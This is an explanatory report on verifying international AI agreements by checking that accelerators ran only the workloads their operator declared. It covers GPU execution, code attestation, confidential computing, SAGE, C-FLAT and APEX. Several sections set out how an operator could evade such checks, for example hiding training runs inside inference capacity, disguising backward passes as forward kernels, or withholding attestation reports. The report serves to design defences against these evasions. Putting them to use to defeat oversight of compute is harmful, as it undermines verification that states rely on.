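# Verifying that declared AI workloads match what accelerators compute

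## How accelerators run AI workloads and what a verifier asks

Verifying a declared AI workload means checking, from outside, that the chips in a data centre did the work their owner says they did, and no other work. These chips are accelerators, processors built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Most of those in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. The operator is the party that runs the accelerators, and its declaration is its statement of the work they do. The verifier checks that declaration independently. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the operator the "Prover" and describes it as a company or a government, with a government body or some third party doing the checking.

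Most interest in this problem comes from proposals for rules on large-scale AI, particularly rules between rival states. Neither side would keep to such rules for long without evidence that the other was doing the same. The evidence each side can get depends on how the accelerators work.

### From a Python program to a kernel

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Running the model means multiplying blocks of input data by blocks of weights, layer after layer. The programmer usually describes this in a fairly short Python program, which does not itself run on the accelerator. According to *Programming Model*, a chapter of NVIDIA's guide to its CUDA software, every application starts on the host, which is an ordinary processor (CPU) and its memory. Host code copies data into the accelerator's memory and launches kernels, which are small programs that the accelerator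 runs on blocks of data, for example to multiply matrices. One launch often starts millions of threads, which all run the same kernel code on different pieces of the data.

Software translates a Python program in several steps before an accelerator runs it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the usual process at Meta and several other developers. PyTorch, a framework for writing AI programs, converts the model into a graph of operations, adds the calculations needed for training and divides the work among many GPUs. CUDA kernels specify each GPU's share, and NVIDIA's proprietary drivers convert the kernels into machine instructions. Compilers often produce only an intermediate form called PTX, which NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* describes as a high-level assembly language. The driver can translate PTX into instructions for the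 particular chip while the application is running, according to NVIDIA's developer notes. So the exact machine code that an accelerator executes may not exist when the program starts.

Google trains on its own accelerators, called TPUs, with its own framework, JAX, but the hardware is broadly similar to GPUs. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes a TPU as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of high-bandwidth memory, which describes a modern GPU about as well. While the model runs, this memory holds its weights and the intermediate results the kernels produce.

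### One training step

During language model training, the host reads a batch of text already split into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with its own number) and copies it to the accelerator. The host then launches kernels in sequence.

The forward pass comes first. Kernels multiply the batch by the first layer's weights, do some simpler arithmetic on the products and write the results, called activations, to memory, where the next layer's kernels read them. The last layer outputs a prediction for each next token. Another kernel compares the predictions with the real text to compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong they were.

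The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight: how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The calculation needs the activations from the forward pass, so a training program has to keep them or compute them again. Last comes the optimiser update, which changes the weights so as to lower the loss. In the simplest version each weight w becomes

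w − η × g

where g is its gradient and η a small step size. The optimisers in common use also store one or two running averages for each weight, which is one reason that training a model takes several times as much memory as serving it.

Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn FLOPs. A common rule of thumb for language models is 2 FLOPs per weight per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. One training step for a model with 70 billion weights and a batch of one million tokens therefore takes about 4.2 × 10^17 FLOPs.

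Frontier models need far more than one accelerator. Meta used 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs to train a version of Llama 3 with 405 billion weights, in an example that Petrie and Aarne take from Meta's own account. There are several ways to divide such a job, and each puts different traffic on the wires:

- In data parallelism, groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the weights and process their own part of the batch. They then exchange gradients and average them before the update.
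- In pipeline parallelism, different machines hold different layers. Activations pass from one machine to the next, and gradients come back.
- Tensor parallelism splits a single layer across accelerators, which must then exchange partial results at every layer.

Tensor parallelism needs so much communication that engineers tend to keep it inside one server, where NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections join the GPUs. The reference page *LLM training* gives a typical combination: tensor parallelism within a server, pipeline parallelism across 16 servers, and data parallelism to extend the job to a thousand. Network cards carry the traffic between racks. In NVIDIA's recent racks, a separate front-end network connects to the internet and to storage, where the operator keeps saved copies of the weights. Because frontier training depends on the fast links between GPUs, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025),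 in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, see them as a good place to check what a cluster is doing.

Training is also often interrupted when the operator is honest. Meta's run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. A verifier should therefore expect a truthful record to include stops, restarts and repeated work. An operator with something to hide could also blame a gap in the record on such an interruption.

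### One inference request

Inference means using a trained model to produce answers. A prompt arrives over the front-end network, and the host turns it into tokens and copies them to accelerators that already hold the weights. In the first phase, prefill, the accelerators run a forward pass over the whole prompt. In the second, decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. Each new token needs another forward pass, and the accelerators keep some intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. The host then turns the generated tokens back into text and sends it to the user.

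Inference has no backward pass or optimiser update, so the weights don't change. But its forward pass is largely the same arithmetic as the forward pass in training, and an operator can use many of the same kernels for both.

Decode can leave most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, which matters a good deal to a verifier. The textbook chapter *Computing Fundamentals* explains that the speed of language-model inference often depends much more on how fast the chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least two. To produce one user's next token, the two chips must read every weight once. Each reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, according to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, so this takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at 2 FLOPs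 per weight, would take 0.07 milliseconds at full speed, so the chips' arithmetic units are idle almost the whole time.

Operators narrow this gap by serving many users together, so that each read of the weights is shared among them, but they seldom close it entirely. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests an evasion that uses the spare capacity to run training as a second process alongside the declared inference.

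### Why the two sides distrust each other

The verifier's main worry is that a developer will hide work. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer with its own data centre who claims to use 80% of its compute for inference and 20% for training, but is actually using the whole facility for one large training run. The developer could also present the parts of a large run as several unrelated small ones. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an organisation that merely suspects its competitors of breaking the rules has a reason to break them too, for fear of falling behind.

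The operator has equally reasonable concerns. Baker and colleagues propose that declarations include model weights, training and usage data, training code, and records such as intermediate results and hardware utilisation. Together these make up most of what an AI company owns. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it, and the training code would show a competitor how to make the next one. Usage data contains customers' private information. A monitoring device that captures everything an accelerator does would also be well suited to espionage, and if it could stop the accelerator, it could be used for sabotage.

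A cloud provider might act as a trusted intermediary within one country. Petrie and Aarne argue that rival states may have no intermediary they would all trust with such detailed knowledge of their AI programmes. The proposals in this field therefore try to let the verifier confirm that a claim is true while learning very little else.

Ordinary customers face a smaller version of the problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that someone who pays for answers from a particular model has no guarantee that this model produced them. A provider could substitute a cheaper one. But the customer only wants to know about the work done on one request, while the verifier of an agreement must also ask about undeclared work.

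### Hashes and signatures

Almost every scheme for handling this distrust relies on two standard tools from cryptography. One is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find different data with that hash. An operator can therefore hand over the hash of a file today, keep the file, and produce it later for inspection. If the operator has changed even one bit, the file's hash will not match the one handed over earlier.

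Petrie and Aarne discuss one approach in which the hardware stores hashes of the accelerator's memory at random moments. At an audit, the developer hands over complete copies of the memory from those moments, and the auditor checks them against the stored hashes. The developer must also provide the programs and inputs that account for the changes from each copy to the next. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all the data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash.

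A digital signature shows who vouches for a message. The signer computes it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. A chip that contains its own private key can sign statements about itself, including reports of the software it has loaded.

A valid hash and signature don't show that a log is true, because an operator can hash and sign an invented log and every check will still succeed.

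### A thousand accelerators for a day

Suppose an operator declares that 1,000 accelerators served a model, M, for 24 hours and did nothing else. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion FLOPs a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI work, which is close enough to 10^15. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the peak capacity of the whole group is

1,000 × 10^15 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^22 operations.

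This figure is a ceiling. Real workloads fall short of it, and decode can fall very far short. It also applies only to matrix multiplication. For other arithmetic, the same chip reaches about 66 trillion FLOPs a second, according to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026). The H100's peak roughly doubles in the coarser 8-bit format, and newer chips are faster in any format. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* puts NVIDIA's B200 at 2,250 trillion FLOPs a second in 16-bit work. To use the ceiling, a verifier has to know which chips the operator has and which number formats it used.

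A single day on this scale may not be worth lying about. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs over 56 days, or about 115,000 GPU-days, and the declared day is less than 1% of that. But an operator that made the same false declaration every day would have a comparable amount of machine time in under four months. At full speed, the training step worked out above (4.2 × 10^17 operations) would occupy all 1,000 accelerators for less than half a second. Real steps take longer, but a hidden run could still proceed in short bursts between users' requests.

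Baker and colleagues split the verifier's job into four parts: checking that the declared uses of the chips are accurate, that those uses have the properties the rules require, that the known clusters have no large undeclared uses, and that there are no undeclared clusters. The fourth part relies on inspections, satellite images and suppliers' records, because examining known accelerators cannot reveal others in a different building. An operator who means to cheat will exploit whichever part the verifier checks least well.

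For the accelerators that the operator did declare, the verifier would want to know at least the following before believing the statement about M:

- Which physical machines does the declaration cover, and what software had each of them loaded?
- Which operations did the accelerators then execute? "Served M" is a description in words, and someone has to turn it into a list of operations definite enough to be wrong.
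- Did the accelerators really carry out each operation on the list, or did the operator fill in plausible results?
- Were the weights in memory the weights of M, and did the prompts come from users? If M is itself subject to rules, what computation produced it?
- What happened in the time and memory that serving M left over, and what data went out over the network?
- Who recorded all this? The operator might have tampered with the recording device, and the verifier might have used it to copy M.
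- Would true answers to everything above settle the question that the rule asks? Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set number of operations. If the operator saved M's answers and trained another model on them, somebody must still decide whether the day's operations count towards that model's total, and no measurement of the accelerators will decide it for them.

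## What code attestation proves

In code attestation, a machine's hardware signs a report of which firmware and software the machine loaded, and in what configuration. This addresses the verifier's first question about the thousand declared accelerators. A valid report shows that a genuine chip from a known manufacturer recorded particular hashes while the machine was starting, then signed them after the verifier requested the report. Any conclusion beyond that needs further assumptions.

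### How a machine produces a report

At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Software on the machine cannot read the private key, so a signature made with it must come from that chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA fuses such a key into the GPU. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, and the B200 belongs to its successor, Blackwell.

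When the machine is switched on, it starts in stages. A small program fixed in the chip loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the operating system. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control. On an ordinary server it then adds the hash to a register that software can extend but never overwrite. If the register holds r and the new component has hash h, the new value is

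r ← H(r ∥ h)

where H is the hash function and ∥ joins two strings. The same components in the same order always give the same final value, and nobody has a practical way to steer the register to a value of their choice. A malicious bootloader could record false hashes for everything it loads, but the firmware before it has already recorded the bootloader's own hash.

Secure boot, a separate safeguard, refuses to load firmware without a valid signature. NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur, and the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset. The verifier still needs the measurements to tell which version is running, because NVIDIA has signed many versions and some may have known flaws.

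To request a report, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the nonce together with the measurements. Without the nonce, an operator could start the approved software on Monday, keep the report, and hand it over on Tuesday after loading different software.

The verifier then follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them, and verifies the signature and the nonce. Finally, it compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that approved components should produce. NVIDIA creates these when it builds each version of its driver software and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. NVIDIA's public service also holds reference values for network cards and switches, according to a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body.

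Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs. Each GPU's entry lists a device identifier, a driver version (590.48.01) and a VBIOS version (97.00.D9.00.35), and shows that secure boot is on and debugging is off. It also has a field called "measres" with the value "success". NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* defines this field as a match between the reported measurements and the reference values.

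A mismatch can have an innocent cause. Some GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by blowing fuses and keep working. This repair changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warned customers that drivers older than r550.127.05 did not recognise the change, so repaired Hopper GPUs could fail attestation. With a thousand accelerators to check, a verifier should expect some innocent failures and decide beforehand how to treat them.

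### A confidential virtual machine joined to a GPU

Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, and a program called a hypervisor can run several of them on one physical server. In confidential computing, the processor stops the hypervisor from reading or altering a virtual machine's memory. The protected area is a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave. Intel's technology for protecting whole virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

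GPUs came later to this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the arrangement as an extension of the trust boundary from the CPU to the GPU. Intel stresses that a GPU is not a complete trusted execution environment on its own, because it relies on the confidential virtual machine to set up the secure connection and manage the flow of data. The sequence, put together from Intel's account and from Nertney and Mandakolathur's, is roughly this:

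1. The operator turns on the GPU's confidential mode and restarts it. The GPU loads its signed firmware and disables its hardware debugging port.
2. The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the whole GPU to it. The CPU measures the virtual machine.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine opens a session with the GPU's firmware. The two carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a standard method by which two parties agree on a secret key over a line that others can read. From then on they encrypt the data that passes between CPU and GPU.
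4. Client software collects two pieces of evidence, the CPU's signed statement about the virtual machine and the GPU's signed report about itself.
5. Intel's attestation service checks the CPU's statement and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA's service. It returns one signed token with both results, which Intel calls composite attestation. A request can cover up to eight GPUs.
6. The driver begins to accept CUDA programs.

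NVIDIA (2025) explains in its release notes that the driver waits for a "GPU-Ready" setting, which either NVIDIA's attestation software or the user can switch on. Whoever controls the virtual machine can therefore run work without attesting anything. A verifier should ask for the signed attestation token, because a GPU can work without anyone having checked it.

### Which components the report covers

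NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service lists what a GPU report measures:

- the fixed hardware configuration
- the firmware and VBIOS
- the state of the hardware after initialisation
- "runtime / dynamic states", meaning the GPU's configuration during operation
- microcode that comes with the driver
- signed data in a proprietary format

The list does not include the user's kernels, the model's weights or the input data, although the word "runtime" might suggest that it does. NVIDIA produces the reference values when it builds its own driver and VBIOS, so it has none for kernels that operators write. Nertney and Mandakolathur also say that attestation comes before the first CUDA program, and that existing kernels should then run as they would on any other GPU.

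The word "driver" in these reports is also misleading. Most of the NVIDIA driver runs on the host, including the part that can translate kernels into machine code. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified version of this host software. A reply explained that the measurement covers the firmware the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the host driver directly. The CPU's measurement of the virtual machine has to cover the host driver, because a clean GPU report alone does not rule out that the operator has modified it.

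The CPU's attestation report can in principle cover more. An operator could put the serving program, its compiled kernels and even the weights into the image that the CPU measures, or use Linux features that hash files as the system reads them. The report would then identify those files, but it would not show which kernels the program launched afterwards or what data they ran on.

NVIDIA also disables the GPU's performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal a customer's workload. Developers read these counters to see how a program is using the chip, and a verifier might have wanted to use them too. A development mode keeps the counters available, but a GPU started in that mode fails attestation.

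### From one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA's documents show that confidential computing now supports multi-GPU workloads. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) says that current GPU implementations do not yet support them, but it takes this outdated claim from an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues.

Hopper already had a partial solution in its Protected PCIe mode, which assigns eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA says that attestation in this mode also covers the switches. The GPUs encrypt their traffic with the CPU but not their NVLink traffic with each other, so someone able to tap the NVLink connections inside the server could read that traffic.

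NVIDIA published two conflicting accounts of Blackwell in August 2025. A white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur describes a mode that joins up to eight GPUs and also encrypts NVLink. The release notes from the same month allow only one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine and call this limit temporary. The white paper probably described the hardware's design, and the release notes what the software supported at the time. The software has since added multi-GPU support. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers architecture, an undated general release, list the B200 with both single-GPU and multi-GPU support, provided that all the GPUs go to the same virtual machine. Intel's June 2026 documentation also covers multi-GPU attestation for the B200.

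According to VentureBeat, Vera Rubin NVL72, NVIDIA's next-generation rack-scale system, extends encryption to every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, along with the NVLink connections, and is the first platform to offer confidential computing for a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that it runs nearly as fast with encryption as without. These are a manufacturer's claims about its own product, and they concern secrecy at least as much as attestation. But the parts around the GPUs can also produce their own attestation reports. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the new NVLink switch and several network cards.

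NVIDIA's existing Grace Blackwell racks may instead get support for "Confidential Bare Metal", according to Super Protocol (2026), a vendor. This arrangement has no confidential virtual machine and leaves the tenant to build and secure the host's operating system and the rest of the software. If this is right, and the tenant is the operator whose declaration is in doubt, the verifier would be attesting a system that the operator had built.

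A thousand H100s would fill 125 eight-GPU servers, each with its own composite report, but those reports don't make the servers a single protected machine. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without going through the CPU, as incompatible with confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell. Large training runs commonly use that feature between servers, so an operator who wanted full attestation would have had to accept slower communication.

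### SAGE and the attestation of a user's kernel

Researchers tried to attest the work itself before hardware support reached the market. The A100, from the Ampere generation before Hopper, has no confidential mode. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger et al., 2023) relies on timing to attest a user's kernel on this chip without any secret key in the GPU.

The verifier in SAGE runs on the same machine as the GPU, inside an SGX enclave, an older Intel design that protects a single program. It loads a verification function onto the GPU, sends it a random challenge and starts a clock. The function computes a checksum of its own code. On each pass through a loop, it reads a word from an address that depends on the checksum so far, adds the word to the checksum, and mixes the result with shifts and multiplications. Since the challenge sets the starting values, nobody can compute the checksum in advance.

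The checksum function is designed to keep all 108 of the A100's multiprocessors busy, use every register, and leave no faster way to compute the result. An attacker who has altered the code must run extra instructions to hide the change, which takes time. If the right checksum arrives within the time limit, the enclave and the GPU establish a shared secret key. The function then checks a hash of the user's kernel and launches the kernel itself, so no one can swap the kernel between the check and the launch.

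Ivanov and colleagues claim that a successful run assures that the user's kernel on the GPU is unmodified, that the GPU has been made to run it, and that it runs without tampering. A firmware report does not provide any of these assurances.

The timing test worked by a narrow margin. The checksum averaged 0.4941 seconds over 100 runs, and the team set the limit at 0.4964 seconds. After they added a single do-nothing instruction to the loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, which is 0.2 milliseconds over the limit.

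That version also lacked a planned defence, in which the function rewrites some of its own instructions as it runs. This is meant to stop an attacker from running an altered function while pointing the checksum at a clean copy elsewhere in memory. When the team added this feature, the GPU fell to 75% of its peak speed because it kept waiting for new instructions, which left idle time an attacker could use. Another variant restored full speed, but the CPU then took between 8 and 39 minutes to check one answer, depending on the machine. The team considered this impractically slow, so the prototype never combined tight timing and self-modification at a usable speed.

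Once SAGE is set up, it adds less than 5% to the running time of any kernel that takes longer than 14.24 milliseconds. This figure excludes encryption overhead. Copying data to the kernel also takes about 2.2 milliseconds longer per gigabyte. Most kernels in language-model inference are much shorter than 14 milliseconds. The whole forward pass in the earlier decode example took about 21 milliseconds, and a forward pass consists of many kernels. The team measured a small two-layer network and left support for libraries such as TensorFlow to later work.

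SAGE's assumptions are a bigger obstacle to its use under an agreement. SAGE assumes that the verifier knows the exact GPU model and its clock speed, and that the attacker can change any software but no hardware. Ivanov and colleagues consider this realistic where the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the machine. But an operator under suspicion owns the machine and could install a faster GPU to gain time for a forgery.

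Hardware attestation has since become the commercial approach, beginning with Hopper. Ivanov and colleagues suggested using both methods together, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) extends the idea from code to data by hashing a model's weights on the GPU that will use them. Hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes, and someone could alter the weights between the check and their use. Hashing on the GPU takes seconds and is meant to close that gap. But Spoczynski and Melara mark hardware attestation of the result as unavailable on current machines, and expect it from TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends a confidential virtual machine's protection to attached devices. Until then, the verifier has to trust the software that reports the hash.

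### What a report takes on trust

Every hardware report depends on the manufacturer. NVIDIA certifies the GPU's key, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and states which certificates are still valid. Intel offers a local verifier that avoids sending each report to NVIDIA, but it still fetches the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA certified a key that someone held outside a real GPU, whether by mistake or under government pressure, the holder could sign any report. Cloud customers may accept this risk, but rival states would both be relying on an American company that one of them has much less reason to trust.

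A matching hash also doesn't show that the firmware is free of back doors or bugs. Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. If a state forced a cloud provider to install a compromised build, the customer could not tell from an unexplained hash. The group suggests either a single vetted audit that all customers can rely on or publishing the software with a log that prevents anyone from secretly replacing it. Either would help against a hidden back door. Accidental bugs are harder to rule out, because an attacker who exploits one after start-up may leave the recorded measurements unchanged. Ansari lists several flaws that researchers have found in Intel's SGX, including Foreshadow and Plundervolt.

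Confidential computing was also built to protect customers from their cloud provider. NVIDIA's stated goals are to stop the host from reading or altering the code and data inside a customer's virtual machine. Under an agreement on AI, the operator may be both the host and the customer. The encryption would then hide the operator's work from the verifier.

Finally, the report is reliable only if nobody has tampered with the chip. NVIDIA's confidential mode is meant to withstand basic physical attacks, such as recording traffic between the CPU and GPU, but Nertney and Mandakolathur say it does not cover sophisticated ones. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken deployed enclaves. An operator has that access every day, along with the time and privacy to use it, which is one reason for proposals to add separate monitoring hardware. Ansari argues that this hardware should show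 evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, but need not be impossible to break into. Someone would have to visit the data centre to inspect it.

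## Why attested code leaves the executed operations open

Suppose the thousand declared accelerators and their hosts are genuine, nobody has tampered with them, and every attestation report is valid. The verifier now knows what software each server loaded. To conclude that the servers spent the day serving model M and did nothing else, the verifier still has to assume that:

1. the loaded software can do only the declared work
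2. it kept running, unaltered, for the whole day
3. the accelerators took instructions from that software alone
4. the weights and prompts were the declared ones
5. the operator handed over a report for every server and every session

Any of these assumptions can be false while every report remains valid.

### How each assumption can fail

Most AI software is general-purpose. A typical server has a Python interpreter, PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries. The interpreter runs whatever script it is given, and PyTorch performs whatever operations the script calls. Hashes of these components therefore identify the software on the machine but not the computation it runs. Adding the script to the measured image helps, but scripts also read configuration files and command-line options, and many load more code as they run.

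An attestation report describes the software at the moment it was loaded. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) points out that attestation alone doesn't show that the software ever ran, or that it finished. Someone could also swap the software between the check and the run. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) describes attacks that change what a program does without changing its code. In return-oriented programming, for example, an attacker overwrites the program's return addresses in memory so that it runs short fragments of its own code in an order the attacker has chosen. The code still matches its hash. *C-FLAT* is concerned with malicious outsiders, but an operator could do the same to its own machine by exploiting a known flaw in an approved library.

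Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check that approved firmware stays in place. A hardware counter could advance on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The verifier could send attestation requests at random times and demand fast replies, or use electricity meters to confirm that the chip ran continuously. These checks would make it hard to replace the firmware temporarily, but they would not reveal which programs the approved firmware ran.

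The host sends the accelerator the programs it runs, and the GPU's own attestation report doesn't list them. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious CPU sends unlogged instructions to an AI chip that follows the rules. An operator could also mix chips that log accurately with chips that keep no logs. As a defence, each chip could require a certificate signed by the verifier before working with another chip in its cluster. A confidential virtual machine gives partial protection because only software inside it can use the GPU. But once the driver is ready, it accepts kernels from any program inside the virtual machine.

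Data usually arrives after the measurements and may not be what the operator says it is. Baker and colleagues warn against assuming that whatever enters a training cluster is the training data and whatever leaves it is the trained model. The operator could hide a forbidden model's weights in harmless-looking output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never crosses the boundary. In the example of model M, a file labelled as M's weights could contain a different model of the same size.

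Finally, a report covers one machine during one session. The thousand accelerators fill 125 servers, and good reports from 124 of them don't show what the last one ran. The operator could also run approved software in the morning and something else in the afternoon, then submit only the morning's report. Baker and colleagues propose that chips keep a protected count of the workload certificates they have issued. If a chip's signed count is 40 and the operator hands over 38 certificates, the verifier knows two are missing. This works only if the chip's system software must issue a certificate for every job.

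### One framework image with two uses

Suppose the verifier has inspected a server image containing Linux, the NVIDIA driver, PyTorch and the usual libraries, and has approved its hashes. One script loads M's weights, waits for prompts and runs forward passes. Another loads the same weights, reads a file of example answers, runs forward and backward passes, and saves new weights. The second script fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

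If the operator supplies the scripts after start-up, a serving job and a fine-tuning job begin with the same boot sequence and produce the same measurements. Their attestation reports will have different nonces and signatures, but nothing in the reports shows which job is which.

The verifier could require an image with no training code, which would be reasonable for a server that only answers users but less so for a developer's research cluster. Reinforcement learning, a common method for improving language models, alternates between generating answers and updating the weights, so its software often includes a complete serving program alongside the training code.

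### One matrix multiplication in two workloads

A verifier who could see the hash of every kernel would know more, though still not enough. Take a layer that multiplies a block of input data X by weights W to give an output Y. During the backward pass, the accelerator receives G, which holds the gradient of the loss for every number in Y. It then performs two more multiplications:

- forward pass: Y = XW
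- gradient for the inputs: GWᵀ
- gradient for the weights: XᵀG

Here ᵀ means that the rows and columns have changed places. If the batch has 4,096 tokens and W is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, each of the three products takes

2 × 4,096 × 8,192 × 8,192 ≈ 5.5 × 10^11 FLOPs.

The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because of the two extra products. For this layer, X and G have the same dimensions, so computing the input gradient differs from a forward pass only in using the transposed weights. Software libraries may have separate compiled kernels for transposed matrices, but an operator could store a transposed copy of W and use the forward-pass kernel for both operations. A log of kernel hashes and dimensions would then show two identical entries.

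The optimiser update can also be hard to spot. In its simplest form, w − η × g, it is a scaled addition, and a forward pass also adds blocks of numbers together. A training job that nobody was trying to hide would normally be easy to recognise from its kernels, since most developers use standard ones for the loss and the optimiser. An operator who wanted to hide a training run could avoid those standard kernels.

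The two workloads differ in where each block comes from and how each product is used, and a kernel's hash contains neither. In serving, Y passes to the next layer and W stays the same, while in training, XᵀG goes into an update that overwrites W.

### Recording the path through a program

Security researchers worked on a related problem for small processors in medical devices, cars and household equipment. Abera and colleagues built C-FLAT, a system that attests a program's control flow, the path it takes through its code.

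Their tool rewrites a program so that every jump, function call and return first passes control to a trusted measuring program in a protected part of the processor. The measuring program keeps a running hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, Nᵢ)

where Nᵢ identifies the block of code that the program has just left. At the end, the device signs the final hash together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier, who has worked out the hashes of legitimate paths in advance, can tell which path the program took.

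Loops would make the number of legitimate hashes unmanageable, because ten repetitions would give a different hash from eleven. C-FLAT therefore hashes the path through a loop separately and reports how many times the program took that path.

The team tried this on a 13,000-instruction program that controls a syringe pump. In one test attack, they changed the variable that sets the dose. The code was unmodified and the path was legitimate, but the loop count revealed the wrong dose. Attestation added 1.2 seconds to a half-millilitre dose, a delay that hardly matters because pumps of this kind can take an hour to deliver that much.

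C-FLAT's delay would matter on an accelerator because it grows in proportion to the number of branches the program takes. Abera and colleagues cite about 5 microseconds for a single switch into the protected part of one ARM processor. The 21-millisecond decode pass calculated earlier would fit only about 4,200 such switches, even with no other work, while one kernel launch can start millions of threads. The team designed C-FLAT for simple, single-threaded programs and expected that larger ones could have too many valid paths to check.

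The main difficulty, which faster hardware wouldn't remove, is that C-FLAT would produce the same record for M's weights as for any other weights of the same dimensions. An ordinary matrix-multiplication kernel follows the same path whatever numbers are in the matrices. C-FLAT caught the altered dose because the alteration changed a loop count. Abera and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that change data without affecting the program's path, and swapping one model's weights for another's would be such an attack.

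### Proving that a program ran

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues set out to prove that a particular program ran from start to finish and produced a particular output. They called their design VAPE in the 2019 version of the paper, while later work such as *Tiny-CFA* (2020) refers to it as APEX. It works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random challenge, along with the memory addresses where the program and its output should be.
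2. The device runs the program. A small circuit watches which instruction the processor is executing, what it writes to memory, and whether anything interrupts it.
3. The circuit sets a one-bit flag, EXEC, to 1 when the program starts at its first instruction. It clears the flag if another program interrupts the run, if a separate component writes to memory during it, or if anyone changes the code or output afterwards. No software can write to this flag.
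4. The device computes a keyed hash over the program, the output, the addresses, the challenge and the flag. The verifier accepts the output only if the hash is correct and the flag is 1.

Checking after the run is important because a program that starts may not finish. An older design called SMART checked the code first and then jumped to it, much as SAGE does on a GPU. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that SMART shows only that the program started, since malware could interrupt it and never let it resume, or a reset could end it early. They used automated tools to prove that their circuit meets its specification. The circuit added about 2% to the registers and 12% to the logic cells of the test processor.

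APEX relies on the simplicity of that processor, which has about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory, runs one program at a time and can block everything else during the run. An H100 has over a million times as much memory. The host, the network cards and the other GPUs constantly copy data into and out of that memory, and several kernels may run at once. If every outside write to memory cleared the flag, the flag would rarely stay at 1. The design also needs a new circuit inside the chip, which only the accelerator's manufacturer could add.

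Both projects also assume that the attacker has no physical access to the device, whereas an operator has it every day.

APEX's proof does not identify the data the program read, either. The hash covers the code and the output, so it would cover the input only if the program copied the input, or a hash of it, into the output. A verifier who can choose the program can easily make it do this.

### When a narrow program is enough

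Much of the gap exists because AI software is general-purpose, so an operator could close much of it by running more specialized software. For example, an image could contain a single program that the verifier has read. The program would accept one weights file, hash it, and stop if the hash is wrong. It would answer prompts, record a hash of each prompt and answer, and include these hashes in the signed report. The image would have no interpreter, training code or way to load more software, and no other program could use the GPU.

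The verifier can reasonably conclude that the declared work took place on that machine in that session, because the program's possible behaviours are known and the hashes fix its data. If the hardware is sound, checking individual operations would add little except protection against bugs and faulty chips. Several existing systems come close to this arrangement.

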